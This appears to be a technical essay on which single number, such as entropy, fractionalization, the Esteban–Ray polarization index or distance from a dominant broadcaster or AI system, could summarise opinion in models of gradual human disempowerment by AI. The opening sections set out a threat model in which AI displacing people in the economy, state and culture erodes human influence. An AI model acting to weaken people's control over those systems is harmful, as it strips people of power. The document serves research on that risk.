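# Choosing a Measure of Culture for Models of Disempowerment: Diversity, Polarization or Alignment with a Dominant Source

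## What is a cultural order parameter, and why would a model need one?

A cultural order parameter is a single number that summarises a population's opinions in a mathematical model of society. The term comes from physics, where an order parameter describes the collective state of many interacting units, such as the atoms in a magnet. A cultural version would be useful for studying how people could gradually lose economic and political power to AI systems or to whoever controls them. Writers on that subject often treat culture, the economy and the state as parts of one connected system. The economy has standard statistics, such as the share of national income that goes to wages, but culture has none, so anyone modelling it must first decide what to measure.

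### From a population's opinions to one number

A cultural order parameter is calculated from the opinion distribution, which is the share of a population that holds each possible position on a question. For example, the European Social Survey asks people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (European unification has already gone too far) to 10 (it should go further). The opinion distribution for that question is eleven shares that add up to one. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a review of how physicists and social scientists model opinions, describes other formats, from a plain yes or no to a continuous scale.

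Even the full list of shares doesn't record who holds which opinion, who talks to whom, or whether the people who want less Europe also want lower taxes. An order parameter leaves out even more, because it reduces the list to one number.

The magnet is the standard case for accepting that loss. Each atom in a piece of iron behaves like a tiny magnet. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007), in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, start from the Ising model, a textbook simplification in which each of N atoms has a "spin" s of either +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, while heat flips them at random. The magnetisation is the average spin:

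m = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

With 1,000 spins, 500 each way gives m = 0, and 900 against 100 gives m = 0.8. Above a critical temperature, heat keeps the spins evenly split and m stays at zero. Below it, most spins settle on one side and m moves away from zero. A physicist can therefore use m to tell which state the metal is in without looking at individual atoms.

Castellano and colleagues point out that the same equations make a crude model of public opinion. The spins represent people, +1 and −1 represent yes and no, and the pull between neighbours represents social influence. Order then means consensus, and disorder means fragmentation. Modellers still use this approach. *Opinion dynamics on social proximity disordered networks* (2026), for example, uses the absolute value of the average opinion as its order parameter, so a value near 1 means most people agree and a small value means they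 do not.

People may not be enough like atoms for this to work. Castellano and colleagues concede that nobody knows the dynamics of a single individual, and they call the simplification in such models huge and unwarranted. They defend it by appealing to universality, the finding in physics that a system's large-scale behaviour often depends on a few general features and hardly at all on the details of its parts. When they wrote, universality in societies was more hoped for than shown, and they themselves complained that models far outnumbered empirical checks.

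Physics also gives limited guidance on which number to pick. Sethna (1992) writes in *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology* that "choosing an order parameter is an art" and that there is often more than one sensible choice. Even for a magnet, the choice depends on the purpose. At low temperatures, Sethna treats the magnetisation as an arrow of fixed length and follows only its direction. To study how magnetism disappears as the metal warms, he lets the length vary as well.

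Sethna also explains why most pieces of iron do not seem magnetic. Their atoms line up only within local regions, which point in different directions and cancel out over the whole piece. Opinions can cancel in the same way. Vieira, Anteneodo and Crokidakis (2016), in *Consequences of nonconformist behaviors in a continuous opinion model*, simulated 10,000 people whose opinions ran from −1 to +1, and used the size of the average opinion as their order parameter. They noted that a value near zero could mean two hostile camps of equal strength, a mass of moderates, or some mixture. The average alone could not distinguish these cases, so they examined the whole opinion distribution. In one version of the model, opinions were spread almost evenly across the range, with a small cluster of extremists at each end.

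Starnini and colleagues give a smaller example in which people can answer −1, 0 or +1. In one population, 85% choose −1 and 15% choose +1. In another, 10% choose −1, 80% choose 0 and 10% choose +1. The first population is closer to consensus if we measure the size of the largest group, 85% against 80%. The second is closer if we measure the average gap between two people drawn at random, about 0.36 against 0.51, because everyone outside the majority in the first population chose the opposite extreme. Starnini and colleagues conclude that "most consensual" has no unique meaning until someone adds a further criterion.

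Removing the sign of the average also removes the information about which side won. A physicist studying a bar of iron may not care whether it magnetised up or down, but in a society where one broadcaster or AI assistant reaches nearly everybody, which side won may be the first thing we need to know.

### Culture in the argument about gradual disempowerment

The case for including culture in such a model comes mainly from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human wants fairly well. They argue that these systems continue to do so partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but more importantly because the systems cannot run without people.

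In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and pay for labour around 60%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes has less need to listen to its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues take these "rentier states" as a warning. Culture's dependence on people is less obvious. They treat ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread, and argue that a variant which badly harmed the people who adopted it tended to disappear along with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.

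AI could take over people's roles in these systems, as workers and soldiers but also as authors, audiences and companions. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as the systems come to need people less, they will drift away from what people want. It would be enough for firms, governments and individuals to keep choosing the cheaper or more capable option, even if no AI system plotted anything.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the three systems can transmit harm as easily as correction, so the systems may not keep one another in check. Companies can lobby governments and buy media outlets. Governments set school curricula and decide what expression is legal. Culture acts on the state through votes, popular pressure and politicians' own beliefs, and on the economy through what people buy and which jobs they will take. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits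 to support its citizens, the citizens depend on the government, which no longer depends on their work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this account, like several related ones, assumes uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is a serious one for modellers, because if a model assumes that AI capability rises smoothly, the loss of human influence may come from that assumption and have little to do with the links between culture, state and economy.

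The process ends in disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as people being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than before, while their share of influence shrinks. Investments or state payments keep their incomes up and elections still take place, but their money and votes affect outcomes less and less. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities or keep basic freedoms, and they can no longer understand the laws and cultural products around them. Relative disempowerment is harder to detect because the usual measures of prosperity can all rise while it happens.

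Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. In some respects, these peoples' cultures are more vibrant than ever. Modern tools have made more elaborate traditional art possible, digital media have spread cultural knowledge more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position beside a culture that AI systems mostly produce and filter.

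A measure of cultural variety for the whole of Canada or the United States could rise as Indigenous art and languages revived, without any change in who controls land, budgets or legislation. A culture can therefore be flourishing or diverse without being powerful, which matters for the choice of an order parameter. This is only one example, and it concerns artistic and communal life more than political opinions. It leaves open whether diversity sometimes protects people's power.

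Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, compares cultural diversity to biodiversity, as a buffer against cascading failure, and regards culture as the critical one of the three systems because it shapes the preferences by which people would notice that something had gone wrong. People know when they have lost a job, but they may not feel any loss when their wants have slowly changed, which is a good reason to measure culture from outside instead of asking people whether they feel disempowered. The biodiversity comparison is only an analogy, though, and Sahoo offers no data showing that humans keep more power in more diverse societies.

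None of these authors proposes a number to summarize a population's opinions. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking cultural indicators such as how much widely consumed content is made by people and how much by AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become. Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four scores: the human share in producing culture, in selecting what reaches audiences, and in social interaction, and the diversity of what AI systems produce or curate. Citizens' assemblies would set the weights. These indicators concern who makes and distributes culture, so a society could score well on them even if everyone held the same opinion, or badly even if opinions stayed as varied as before.

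Kulveit and colleagues understand culture to include beliefs, practices, values and all forms of art and media, so opinions are only part of it. They are a convenient part to start with because they directly influence votes and purchases, and because, as Starnini and colleagues note, researchers often formalise norms and values in much the same way.

### What the number has to do

A modeller could in principle keep the whole opinion distribution, but this would add many equations to the model. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) presents a coupled model of the usual form, with one variable each for human cognitive capacity, the quality of society's shared data and the capability of AI models. Each variable has an equation for how fast it changes, and the equations form a loop in which people's abilities affect the data, the data affect the AI, and reliance on the AI affects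 people's abilities. Representing culture as one number would add one equation and a handful of links to a model like this, while using the eleven shares from a single survey question would add up to eleven equations, each with its own links to the economy and the state. Nobody has measured most of those links.

So there is a real gain from a single number, provided it is the right one. Three tests help to decide.

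The number should affect political or economic power. If it changes while everything else stays the same, people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes should change. Even a strong correlation with power fails this test if it exists only because both respond to the spread of AI.

A cultural order parameter should also be possible to estimate from data, which in practice means surveys, election returns or the records of online platforms. This is difficult because people do not always express in public what they think in private. Starnini and colleagues describe how fear of standing alone can silence people who hold an unpopular view, so the opinions recorded on a platform may differ from those its users hold.

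Finally, the number should be enough to predict its own later value, a property called closure. Two populations with the same value today should, under the same conditions, have about the same value tomorrow. The simulation by Vieira and colleagues gives a reason to worry about closure. A population split into two hostile camps and a population of moderates can both have an average of zero, and there is little reason to expect them to respond alike to the same news.

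The candidates fall into four families:

- Diversity measures, such as opinion entropy and fractionalization, rise as people spread themselves more evenly over more positions.
- The consensus fraction is the share of the population in the largest group of people who agree.
- Polarization measures, of which the Esteban–Ray index is the best known in economics, rise when large groups stand far apart.
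- Measures of alignment with a dominant source describe how closely people's opinions match the position of a broadcaster, platform, state or AI system that a large part of the population hears from directly.

Diversity, polarization and alignment require different information. To measure diversity, or consensus on a question with a few fixed answers, a researcher needs only the share of the population holding each position. Measuring polarization also requires some estimate of how far apart the positions are. To measure alignment, the researcher has to look outside the population to establish where the dominant source stands.

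## How are diversity, consensus and polarization calculated?

Measures of diversity, consensus and polarization are all calculated from the distribution of opinions, and four small populations can show how they differ. Suppose a survey asks people how much they agree with a statement and offers five answers, which we score as 0 (complete disagreement), 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 (complete agreement).

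- Population A: a fifth of the people give each answer.
- Population B: half the people are at 0 and half at 1.
- Population C: everyone is at 0.5.
- Population D: everyone is at 1.

In the formulas below, nᵢ is the share of people at position i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between positions i and j. For example, the distance between 0.25 and 1 is 0.75.

### Measures that use only the shares

Opinion entropy is the Shannon entropy of the shares:

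H = −Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ

Shannon entropy (H) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer of a randomly chosen person is. In C and D the answer is certain, so H = 0. In B one yes-or-no question would be enough to identify the answer, so H = 1. In A, H is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, the highest value possible with five positions.

Bits are awkward for comparing populations, because doubling the number of equally common opinions from eight to sixteen only raises H from 3 bits to 4. Raising 2 to the power H gives a more natural figure, the effective number of opinions, which is 5 in A, 2 in B and 1 in C and D. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains it as the number of types in an imaginary collection that is just as diverse but has equally common types.

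Fractionalization is the chance that two people drawn at random hold different positions:

F = Σ nᵢ(1 − nᵢ) = 1 − Σ nᵢ²

Two people from A have a one-in-five chance of giving the same answer, so F = 0.8. In B the chance is one in two, so F = 0.5. In C and D everyone gives the same answer, so F = 0.

The consensus fraction, S, is the size of the largest group divided by the total population. It is 0.2 in A, 0.5 in B, and 1 in C and D. Modellers often use it with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's simulation of how culture spreads. Each simulated person has a list of cultural features, such as religion or favourite sport, and copies features more readily from neighbours who are already similar. Gandica, Charmell and colleagues (2018), in *Cluster size entropy in the Axelrod model of social influence*, describe the model's usual order parameter as the size of the largest cluster of connected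 people who share every feature, divided by the number of people. Two identical communities with no link between them therefore count as two clusters. Surveys rarely record who is connected to whom, so in survey work S is the share of people who give the most popular answer.

Gandica and colleagues also use cluster size entropy, a measure from earlier work in statistical physics that is easy to confuse with opinion entropy. It reflects how hard it is to guess the size of a random person's cluster. It is zero both when everyone belongs to one cluster and when everyone is in a cluster of one, because in each case all clusters have the same size. It is highest in between, where large and small clusters coexist. This makes it useful for locating the point where a simulated society changes from many cultures to one, which it did more precisely than S in their simulations. It would be misleading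 as a measure of diversity, because total fragmentation and total consensus get the same score.

Entropy, F and S are more closely related than they look. Each one is a transformation of a Hill number, a way of counting types that ecologists developed for species. A parameter q controls how much rare types count:

effective number of order q = (Σ nᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

With q = 0, the formula counts every occupied position equally. As q approaches 1, it gives the effective number calculated from entropy. With q = 2 it gives 1/(1 − F), and as q grows without limit it approaches 1/S, which depends only on the size of the largest group. A population with half its people at 0 and an eighth at each of the other four positions has 5 effective opinions at q = 0, 4 at q = 1, 3.2 at q = 2 and 2 in the limit. Its consensus fraction is the same as B's, although the half outside its largest group is spread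 over four positions and the corresponding half of B is all at one.

No single value of q is correct, but q = 1 has a practical advantage. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* reports a proof that, among measures meeting the standard requirements, only the one with q = 1 lets a researcher split total diversity into independent within-group and between-group parts. A modeller could use it to separate the diversity of opinion within each region of a country from the differences between regions.

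### Adding the distance between opinions

All the formulas so far would give the same results if we shuffled the five positions. A population split equally between 0.5 and 0.75 has the same entropy, fractionalization and consensus fraction as B, although its two halves nearly agree.

This also makes the measures sensitive to how a pollster words the answers. If a pollster replaces "agree" with "agree" and "definitely agree", and the people in D divide evenly between them, entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit even though nobody has changed their mind. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists principles that ecologists expect a diversity measure to meet, including that merging two identical types should change nothing and that diversity should fall when types become more alike. Hill numbers meet such principles only on the assumption that all types are completely dissimilar.

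Rao's quadratic entropy takes similarity into account:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ nⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is any chosen measure of how dissimilar positions i and j are, and Q is the average dissimilarity between two people drawn at random. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) shows that Q equals fractionalization when every aᵢⱼ between different types is 1, and twice the variance when aᵢⱼ is the squared distance between positions. Using unsquared distances gives the average gap between two people, which is how Starnini and colleagues compared their two small populations of −1s, 0s and +1s.

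Variance is the average squared distance from the population's mean opinion, which is 0.5 in both A and B. People in A are 0, 0.25 or 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.125. Everyone in B is 0.5 away, so the variance is 0.25, the maximum possible when opinions range from 0 to 1. The population split between 0.5 and 0.75 has a variance of only about 0.016.

The measure should include distance, but researchers have to supply it. Survey answers on a numbered scale provide rough distances, if we accept that the step from 0 to 0.25 means as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.75. Religions, languages and unordered political choices may have no such scale. Esteban and Ray note in *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* that when distance isn't monetary, the available data usually don't allow a reasonable estimate of it. Researchers then commonly set all distances to 1, sometimes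 without saying so, which reduces the measure to fractionalization.

### The Esteban–Ray index

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray introduced their polarization index in 1994, originally for incomes. They wanted to measure how far a society is divided into a few large camps whose members resemble one another and differ sharply from everyone else. Variance only partly captures this, because it measures how far people are from the average, not whether they form camps.

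Their index combines two ingredients. Identification is a person's sense of belonging with people like themselves, and the formula assumes that it grows with the size of the group. Alienation is the sense of being far from somebody else, and it grows with distance. The antagonism that a member of group i feels towards a member of group j is the product of the two, nᵢ^β × dᵢⱼ. Adding this up over every pair of people gives

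P = Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ^(1+β) nⱼ dᵢⱼ

One factor of nᵢ is the share of people who feel the antagonism, nⱼ is the share they feel it towards, and the extra factor nᵢ^β represents identification. With β = 1, the people at 0 in population B contribute 0.5² × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125. The people at 1 contribute the same, so P = 0.25. In population A, each ordered pair of groups contributes 0.2² × 0.2 = 0.008 times the distance between them. These distances add up to 10, so P = 0.08.

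If β = 0, group size no longer affects how strongly anyone feels. The formula becomes Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ nⱼ dᵢⱼ, which is the raw Gini index, or the average gap between two people. Published Gini coefficients for income also divide by twice the average income, but that makes little sense on an opinion scale, where the zero is arbitrary. The raw Gini is already higher for B (0.5) than for A (0.4). Raising β increases the ratio of B's score to A's from 1.25 at β = 0 to about 3.1 at β = 1 and 5.4 at β = 1.6.

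Esteban and Ray justified the formula with axioms, conditions they thought any polarization measure should meet. One is that if one society is more polarized than another, it should remain so when both populations grow by the same factor. The other three describe changes that should raise polarization.

In the first of these changes, a large group faces two small groups that are close together, and the small groups merge at their midpoint. Suppose 60% of people are at 0, 20% at 0.75 and 20% at 1, so the last two groups merge at 0.875. With β = 1, P rises from 0.172 to 0.21 because the two small groups now form a single group of 40%. Variance falls from 0.190 to 0.184, and entropy, fractionalization and the raw Gini also fall. P differs from a measure of spread in this case, which is the reason β has to be greater than zero.

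Under the second axiom, polarization should rise when a group between a larger and a smaller camp, already nearer the smaller one, moves further from the larger one. The third axiom covers a middle group that shrinks as equal numbers of its members move to two equal camps on either side.

That third axiom limits how large β can be. If 80% of people are at 0.5 and 10% are at each end, moving a sixteenth of the middle group to each end changes the shares to 15%, 70% and 15%. With β = 1, P rises from 0.074 to 0.096, as the axiom requires. With β = 3, it falls from 0.041 to 0.037, because the middle group's identification dominates the sum and that group has shrunk. The 1994 work allowed β up to about 1.6. In *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, Esteban and Ray give the range from a later version for continuous distributions, 0.25 to 1, and use an additional axiom to fix β at 1.

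Even without distances, P and F behave differently as the number of groups grows. If we set all distances and β to 1, P becomes Σ nᵢ²(1 − nᵢ), a version that the economist Marta Reynal-Querol proposed for ethnic and religious groups. It falls from 0.25 for two equal groups to about 0.22 for three, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. For the same numbers of groups, F rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9.

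Economists built a rival family of measures to track the decline of the middle class. *Comparing Polarization Measures* (Esteban and Ray, 2010) calls these measures of "bipolarization", because the median splits the population into two halves and the measures rise as people move away from it. Both families assume that isolated individuals should count for almost nothing, and that polarization should rise as groups become internally more alike and as they move apart. The families can disagree when there are more than two groups. If an evenly spread population gathered into three tight clusters, Esteban and Ray would expect polarization to increase. The axioms of bipolarization don't guarantee this, because many people in the central cluster have moved closer to the median. The Esteban–Ray family is therefore the safer choice for opinions on a question with three serious answers.

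### The four populations compared

| Measure | A: evenly spread | B: split between 0 and 1 | C: all at 0.5 | D: all at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion entropy (bits) | 2.32 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective number of opinions | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractionalization, F | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Consensus fraction, S | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy, squared distances | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
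| Raw Gini (P with β = 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Esteban–Ray index, P (β = 1) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A is the most diverse population and B is the most polarized. Entropy, the effective number and fractionalization are highest in A, and every measure that uses distance is highest in B. The consensus fraction is higher in B than in A, because half of B's people agree with one another and only a fifth of A's do. A modeller who interprets a rise in S as growing harmony would therefore count a move from A to B as progress.

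The measures conflict only when there are three or more positions. On a yes-or-no question, every measure in the table depends only on the size of the minority, and all of them show more division as the minority approaches half the population. Two-state models like the magnet therefore give no basis for choosing between diversity and polarization.

### Recent disputes over the polarization index

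The 1994 paper included a theorem that only this formula satisfies the axioms. *A characterization of the Esteban–Ray polarization measures* (Kawada, Nakamura and Sunada, 2018) gives a counterexample and repairs the theorem by strengthening the axiom about mergers.

*Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, 2025) raises a more consequential objection. The original proof treats people as infinitely divisible, so a group can be arbitrarily small, but a real group has at least one member. Without the assumption of infinite divisibility, the same axioms allow a family of indices in which alienation can grow faster than distance, for example with the square of distance.

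They also worked out what each axiom contributes. The scaling condition requires antagonism to equal group size raised to some exponent, multiplied by a function of distance. Their version of the merger axiom requires only that the exponent be above zero. The axiom about the middle group's move requires each extra step of distance to add at least as much alienation as the step before. The axiom about the vanishing middle links the exponent to the function of distance, permitting an exponent up to about 1.6 in general and about 1.9 if distance is squared. This breakdown helps researchers who doubt one of the axioms. For example, a researcher who believes that alienation levels off at large distances can drop the axiom about the middle group's move and keep the rest.

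The choice of index within the family can reverse which of two distributions ranks as more polarized. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol consider three equal camps whose middle camp breaks up, with half of its members moving almost all the way to each extreme. Suppose the camps are at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the movers go to 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, the classical index falls from 0.148 to 0.137 even though the middle has emptied, while the version with squared distances rises from 0.111 to 0.126. In their calculations, the classical index counterintuitively ranks the split distribution as less polarized for every exponent from about 0.3 upwards, while the squared version gives the expected order over the entire range up to 1.6.

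Squaring the distance fixes the ranking but not, in my calculation's terms, the underlying oddity, which lies in identification.

The formula treats people at 0 and people at 0.1 as two separate groups who do not identify with each other at all. If the movers covered the remaining 0.1, the groups would merge and both versions of the index would jump to 0.25.

Sorting opinions into bins removes that jump, but the result then depends on the bins. *A Multi-Agent Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (Alvim, Amorim and colleagues, 2021) divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bins, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", and treats everyone in a bin as holding the midpoint opinion, so 0 and 0.1 count as the same. With these bins and β = 1, the classical index for the three camps now rises from 0.119 to 0.2 when the middle breaks up. The number of answer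 options on a questionnaire can therefore determine whether measured polarization goes up or down.

*Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) treats a population as polarized if it would take a lot of effort to bring everyone to the same position. The score is the lowest total effort needed to do so, across all possible meeting points. In the simplest version, effort is the number of people times the distance they move. With 20 people at 0, 30 at 0.8 and 50 at 1, the meeting point that requires the least effort is 0.8, and the effort is 20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 26. Using shares instead of head counts, A scores 0.3, B scores 0.5, and C and D score 0.

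The general version raises group size to one power and distance to another. With a size power of 1 and a distance power of 2, the measure is the variance multiplied by the number of people. A size power above 1 gives large groups extra weight, much as β does in P. Aranda and colleagues prove that the measure then satisfies all three of Esteban and Ray's axioms about change.

The two approaches give opposite results when some moderates move slightly away from the centre. Aranda and colleagues begin with a quarter of people at each extreme and half at 0.5. Some of the moderates then move, so that 30% of people are at 0.5, 10% at 0.4 and 10% at 0.6. The Esteban–Ray index with an exponent of 0.8 drops from about 0.53 to 0.44, because a bloc of half the population has split into three smaller ones. Minimal effort rises, because the people who moved are now a short distance from the middle. Aranda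 and colleagues count the drop as a failure of the older index. I doubt that the example proves this, because a less cohesive centre may have less political influence, and a measure built on group identity ought to reflect that.

The verdict depends on whether polarization means distance from agreement or antagonism between blocs.

Minimal effort and P can both fall while a small radical group forms, which matters to modellers who worry about extremist movements. In an example from Aranda and colleagues, 40 people start at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75, and one person then moves from 0.75 to 1. With both powers set to 2, the minimal effort falls slightly, from 276.9 to 274.2, and stays below its starting value until about 17 people have moved. P with β = 1 also falls a little, because the new group is too small to add much polarization and the group it left has shrunk. Variance, by contrast, rises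 as soon as the first person moves.

Expert opinion offers a partial check on the formulas. The psychologists Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima asked sixty polarization researchers to rate fifteen invented opinion distributions from 0 to 100. Aranda and colleagues compared the experts' ranking with each formula's ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree on every pair. Minimal effort with a size power of 2 and a distance power of 1.15 reached about 0.89, as did the Esteban–Ray index with β = 0.8. The simplest version of minimal effort reached 0.77, and the Esteban–Ray index with β = 1.6 reached only 0.52. The tie at 0.89 is weak evidence for either measure, since Aranda and colleagues chose the minimal effort powers that best fit these same fifteen cases. The poor result for β = 1.6 is more informative, because modellers use that value. Alvim and colleagues, for example,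 adopt it as Esteban and Ray's suggestion, although it is the upper limit of the range.

All these examples involve a single question. Aleskerov and Oleynik (2016), in *Multidimensional Polarization Index and its Application*, measure polarization across several issues by taking the average distance between each group and the population's centre of mass, scaled so that the maximum is 1. With two issues, each group's position is a point in a square, and two equal camps in opposite corners score 1. Four equal camps, one in each corner, also score 1, although this population has twice as many effective opinions and no two-sided conflict. Aleskerov and Oleynik applied the index to votes in the Russian State Duma from 1994 to 2003 and found that the chamber was less polarized when its confrontation with the executive was more severe.

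### Party sorting, dislike and the location of a consensus

People also use "polarization" for two things that these formulas do not measure when applied to opinions. One is sorting, the degree to which opinions line up with party. Suppose population B has two parties of equal size. Each party could draw half its supporters from each camp, or one party's supporters could all be at 0 and the other's all at 1. Someone who knew a person's party could predict their opinion perfectly in the second case but no better than chance in the first. The opinion distribution is the same in both cases, so every number in the table is too.

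Measuring sorting requires data on party membership as well as opinion. Aleskerov and Oleynik describe how the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal track the distance between the average Republican and the average Democrat in the US Congress. In the two versions of B, that kind of gap would be 0 and 1. Aleskerov and Oleynik object that party averages don't show how tightly each party's members cluster. The gap also doesn't separate sorting from spread, since it can widen when people change their minds or when they change parties.

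The other is affective polarization, the dislike or distrust that people feel towards supporters of the other side. It can be high even in population C, where rival partisans might detest each other while giving the same answer to the question. Despite their names, the identification and alienation terms in P are calculated from group size and distance, without asking people how they feel. However, Esteban and Ray allow dᵢⱼ to stand for the alienation that one group feels towards another. A researcher with survey ratings of how warmly people regard each party could calculate dᵢⱼ from them, and P would then describe feelings instead of opinions.

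The last two columns of the table are identical, which matters more for a study of disempowerment. Every measure in the table depends on the sizes of groups and, at most, the distances between people, so it stays the same if everybody moves by the same amount in the same direction along the scale. Aranda and colleagues prove this for minimal effort. In simulations by Alvim and colleagues, six people start out deeply divided over the claim that vaccines are safe. They reach a consensus fairly against the claim under one pattern of influence and a consensus less opposed to it under another, but the polarization index ends at zero both times.

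Gandica and colleagues found something similar for the consensus fraction, S, when they added mass media to Axelrod's model as a fixed message that people consult with some probability. At intermediate media strengths, one large cultural cluster could form that shared nothing with the message. S was high in such cases because many people agreed with each other, but it does not measure whether they agreed with the media.

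The mean opinion distinguishes C (0.5) from D (1), and so does the meeting point found by the minimal-effort calculation. But the mean is also 0.5 in A and B, and neither the mean nor the meeting point shows whose position the population has reached. Showing that requires a reference point outside the population, from which to calculate source distance.

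## How is alignment with a dominant source measured?

The simplest measure of alignment is the source-aligned share, the share of the population that holds the dominant source's position. Source distance also takes account of how far away everyone else is. If the source is at position s, and a share nᵢ of people are at position xᵢ, then

average distance = Σ nᵢ |xᵢ − s|

mean squared distance = Σ nᵢ (xᵢ − s)²

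Suppose populations A to D all hear from a national broadcaster that completely agrees with the survey statement, so s = 1.

| Measure | A: evenly spread | B: split between 0 and 1 | C: all at 0.5 | D: all at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-aligned share | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean squared distance | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance of opinion | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
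| Squared gap between average opinion and source | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three alignment measures now distinguish C from D. They give conflicting results for B, which has a larger source-aligned share than A or C but also the greatest mean squared distance, because half its people are as far from the broadcaster as the scale allows. Average distance is the same for A, B and C. When the source is at the end of the scale, everyone is on the same side of it, so the average distance equals the gap between the source and the average opinion.

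In each column, the last two rows add up to the mean squared distance. To see why, write m for the average opinion and split each person's distance from the source into two parts:

xᵢ − s = (xᵢ − m) + (m − s)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (xᵢ − m)², (m − s)² and a cross term, 2(xᵢ − m)(m − s). The cross term averages to zero over the population, because deviations above and below the mean cancel out. That leaves

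mean squared source distance = variance of opinion + (m − s)²

Mean squared distance can therefore fall without anyone adopting the source's position. If population A turned into population C, it would drop by a third, from 0.375 to 0.25, although the average opinion would be no closer to the broadcaster's and nobody would hold the broadcaster's position any more. To find out whether a population is moving towards a source, a modeller should track m − s and record the variance separately.

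Published agreement scores can mix the two in the same way. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared AI models with Swiss members of parliament on Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find like-minded candidates. Answers count as 0, 25, 75 or 100, and the agreement score is 100 minus a multiple of the mean squared difference. If a model answers 75, a party whose members all answer 100 scores about 94. A party with three-quarters of its members at 100 and a quarter at 0 scores only about 81, even though its average answer is 75. Barmettler found nearly the same left-to-right pattern with absolute differences. Squaring therefore doesn't explain the pattern, but divisions within parties still could, because they increase absolute differences too.

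### Sources that give more than one answer

A source may have a distribution of positions on a single question. A newspaper may print opposing columns, and an AI system may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Barmettler put 48 Swiss referenda to leading AI models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on about 98% of the referenda, but a model from the French company Mistral did so on only half.

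The Wasserstein distance between the opinion distribution and the source's distribution is the smallest average distance that people's opinions would have to move for the two distributions to match. If the source always gives the same answer, this is the average distance from people's opinions to that answer.

Suppose instead that the source answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Population B already matches it, so its distance is 0. In A, the people at 0.25 and 0.75 would move to the nearer end and the people at 0.5 would split between the two ends, for a distance of 0.2. C and D are both 0.5 away.

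People can disagree with what they hear from the source even when the distributions match. If the source chose each answer by coin toss, people in B would hear the opposite view half the time. If it told each person what that person already believed, they would never hear the opposite view. The Wasserstein distance is zero in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a record of who heard which answer.

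### Agreement, exposure and responsiveness

Source distance and the source-aligned share measure agreement with the source. Exposure measures how many people hear from the source and how much of their attention it gets. Source responsiveness measures how far the average opinion moves when the source's position moves by one unit.

A simple model shows why agreement and responsiveness can come apart:

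x = (1 − w)b + ws

Here x is a person's opinion, b is the view they would hold independently, s is the source's position and w is the weight they give to the source, from 0 to 1.

Suppose everyone in two populations, E and F, has an independent view of 0.5, and the source is also at 0.5. People in E ignore the source (w = 0), while people in F give it a weight of 0.8. Everyone is at 0.5, so the source distance is 0 and the source-aligned share is 1 in each population. If the source then moves to 1, E stays at 0.5, while F moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. Responsiveness was 0 in E and 0.8 in F throughout, but no survey taken before the move could have shown the difference.

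Rearranging the model shows what such a survey misses:

x − s = (1 − w)(b − s)

People can be close to a source because they give it a lot of weight (w) or because the position they would hold without it (b) is already close to it. A survey can measure a person's current position (x) and the source's position (s), but it can't separate w from b. The person closer to the source can even be the one it influenced less. For example, if the source is at 1, a person with b = 0 and w = 0.3 ends up at 0.3, while a person with b = 0.9 and w = 0 stays at 0.9. The second person is closer to the source, but the source influenced only the first.

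Responsiveness depends on both exposure and the weight people give the source. If half the population hears the source and gives it a weight of 0.4, the average opinion moves by 0.2 for each unit the source moves. It would move by the same amount if a fifth of the population heard the source and adopted its position completely.

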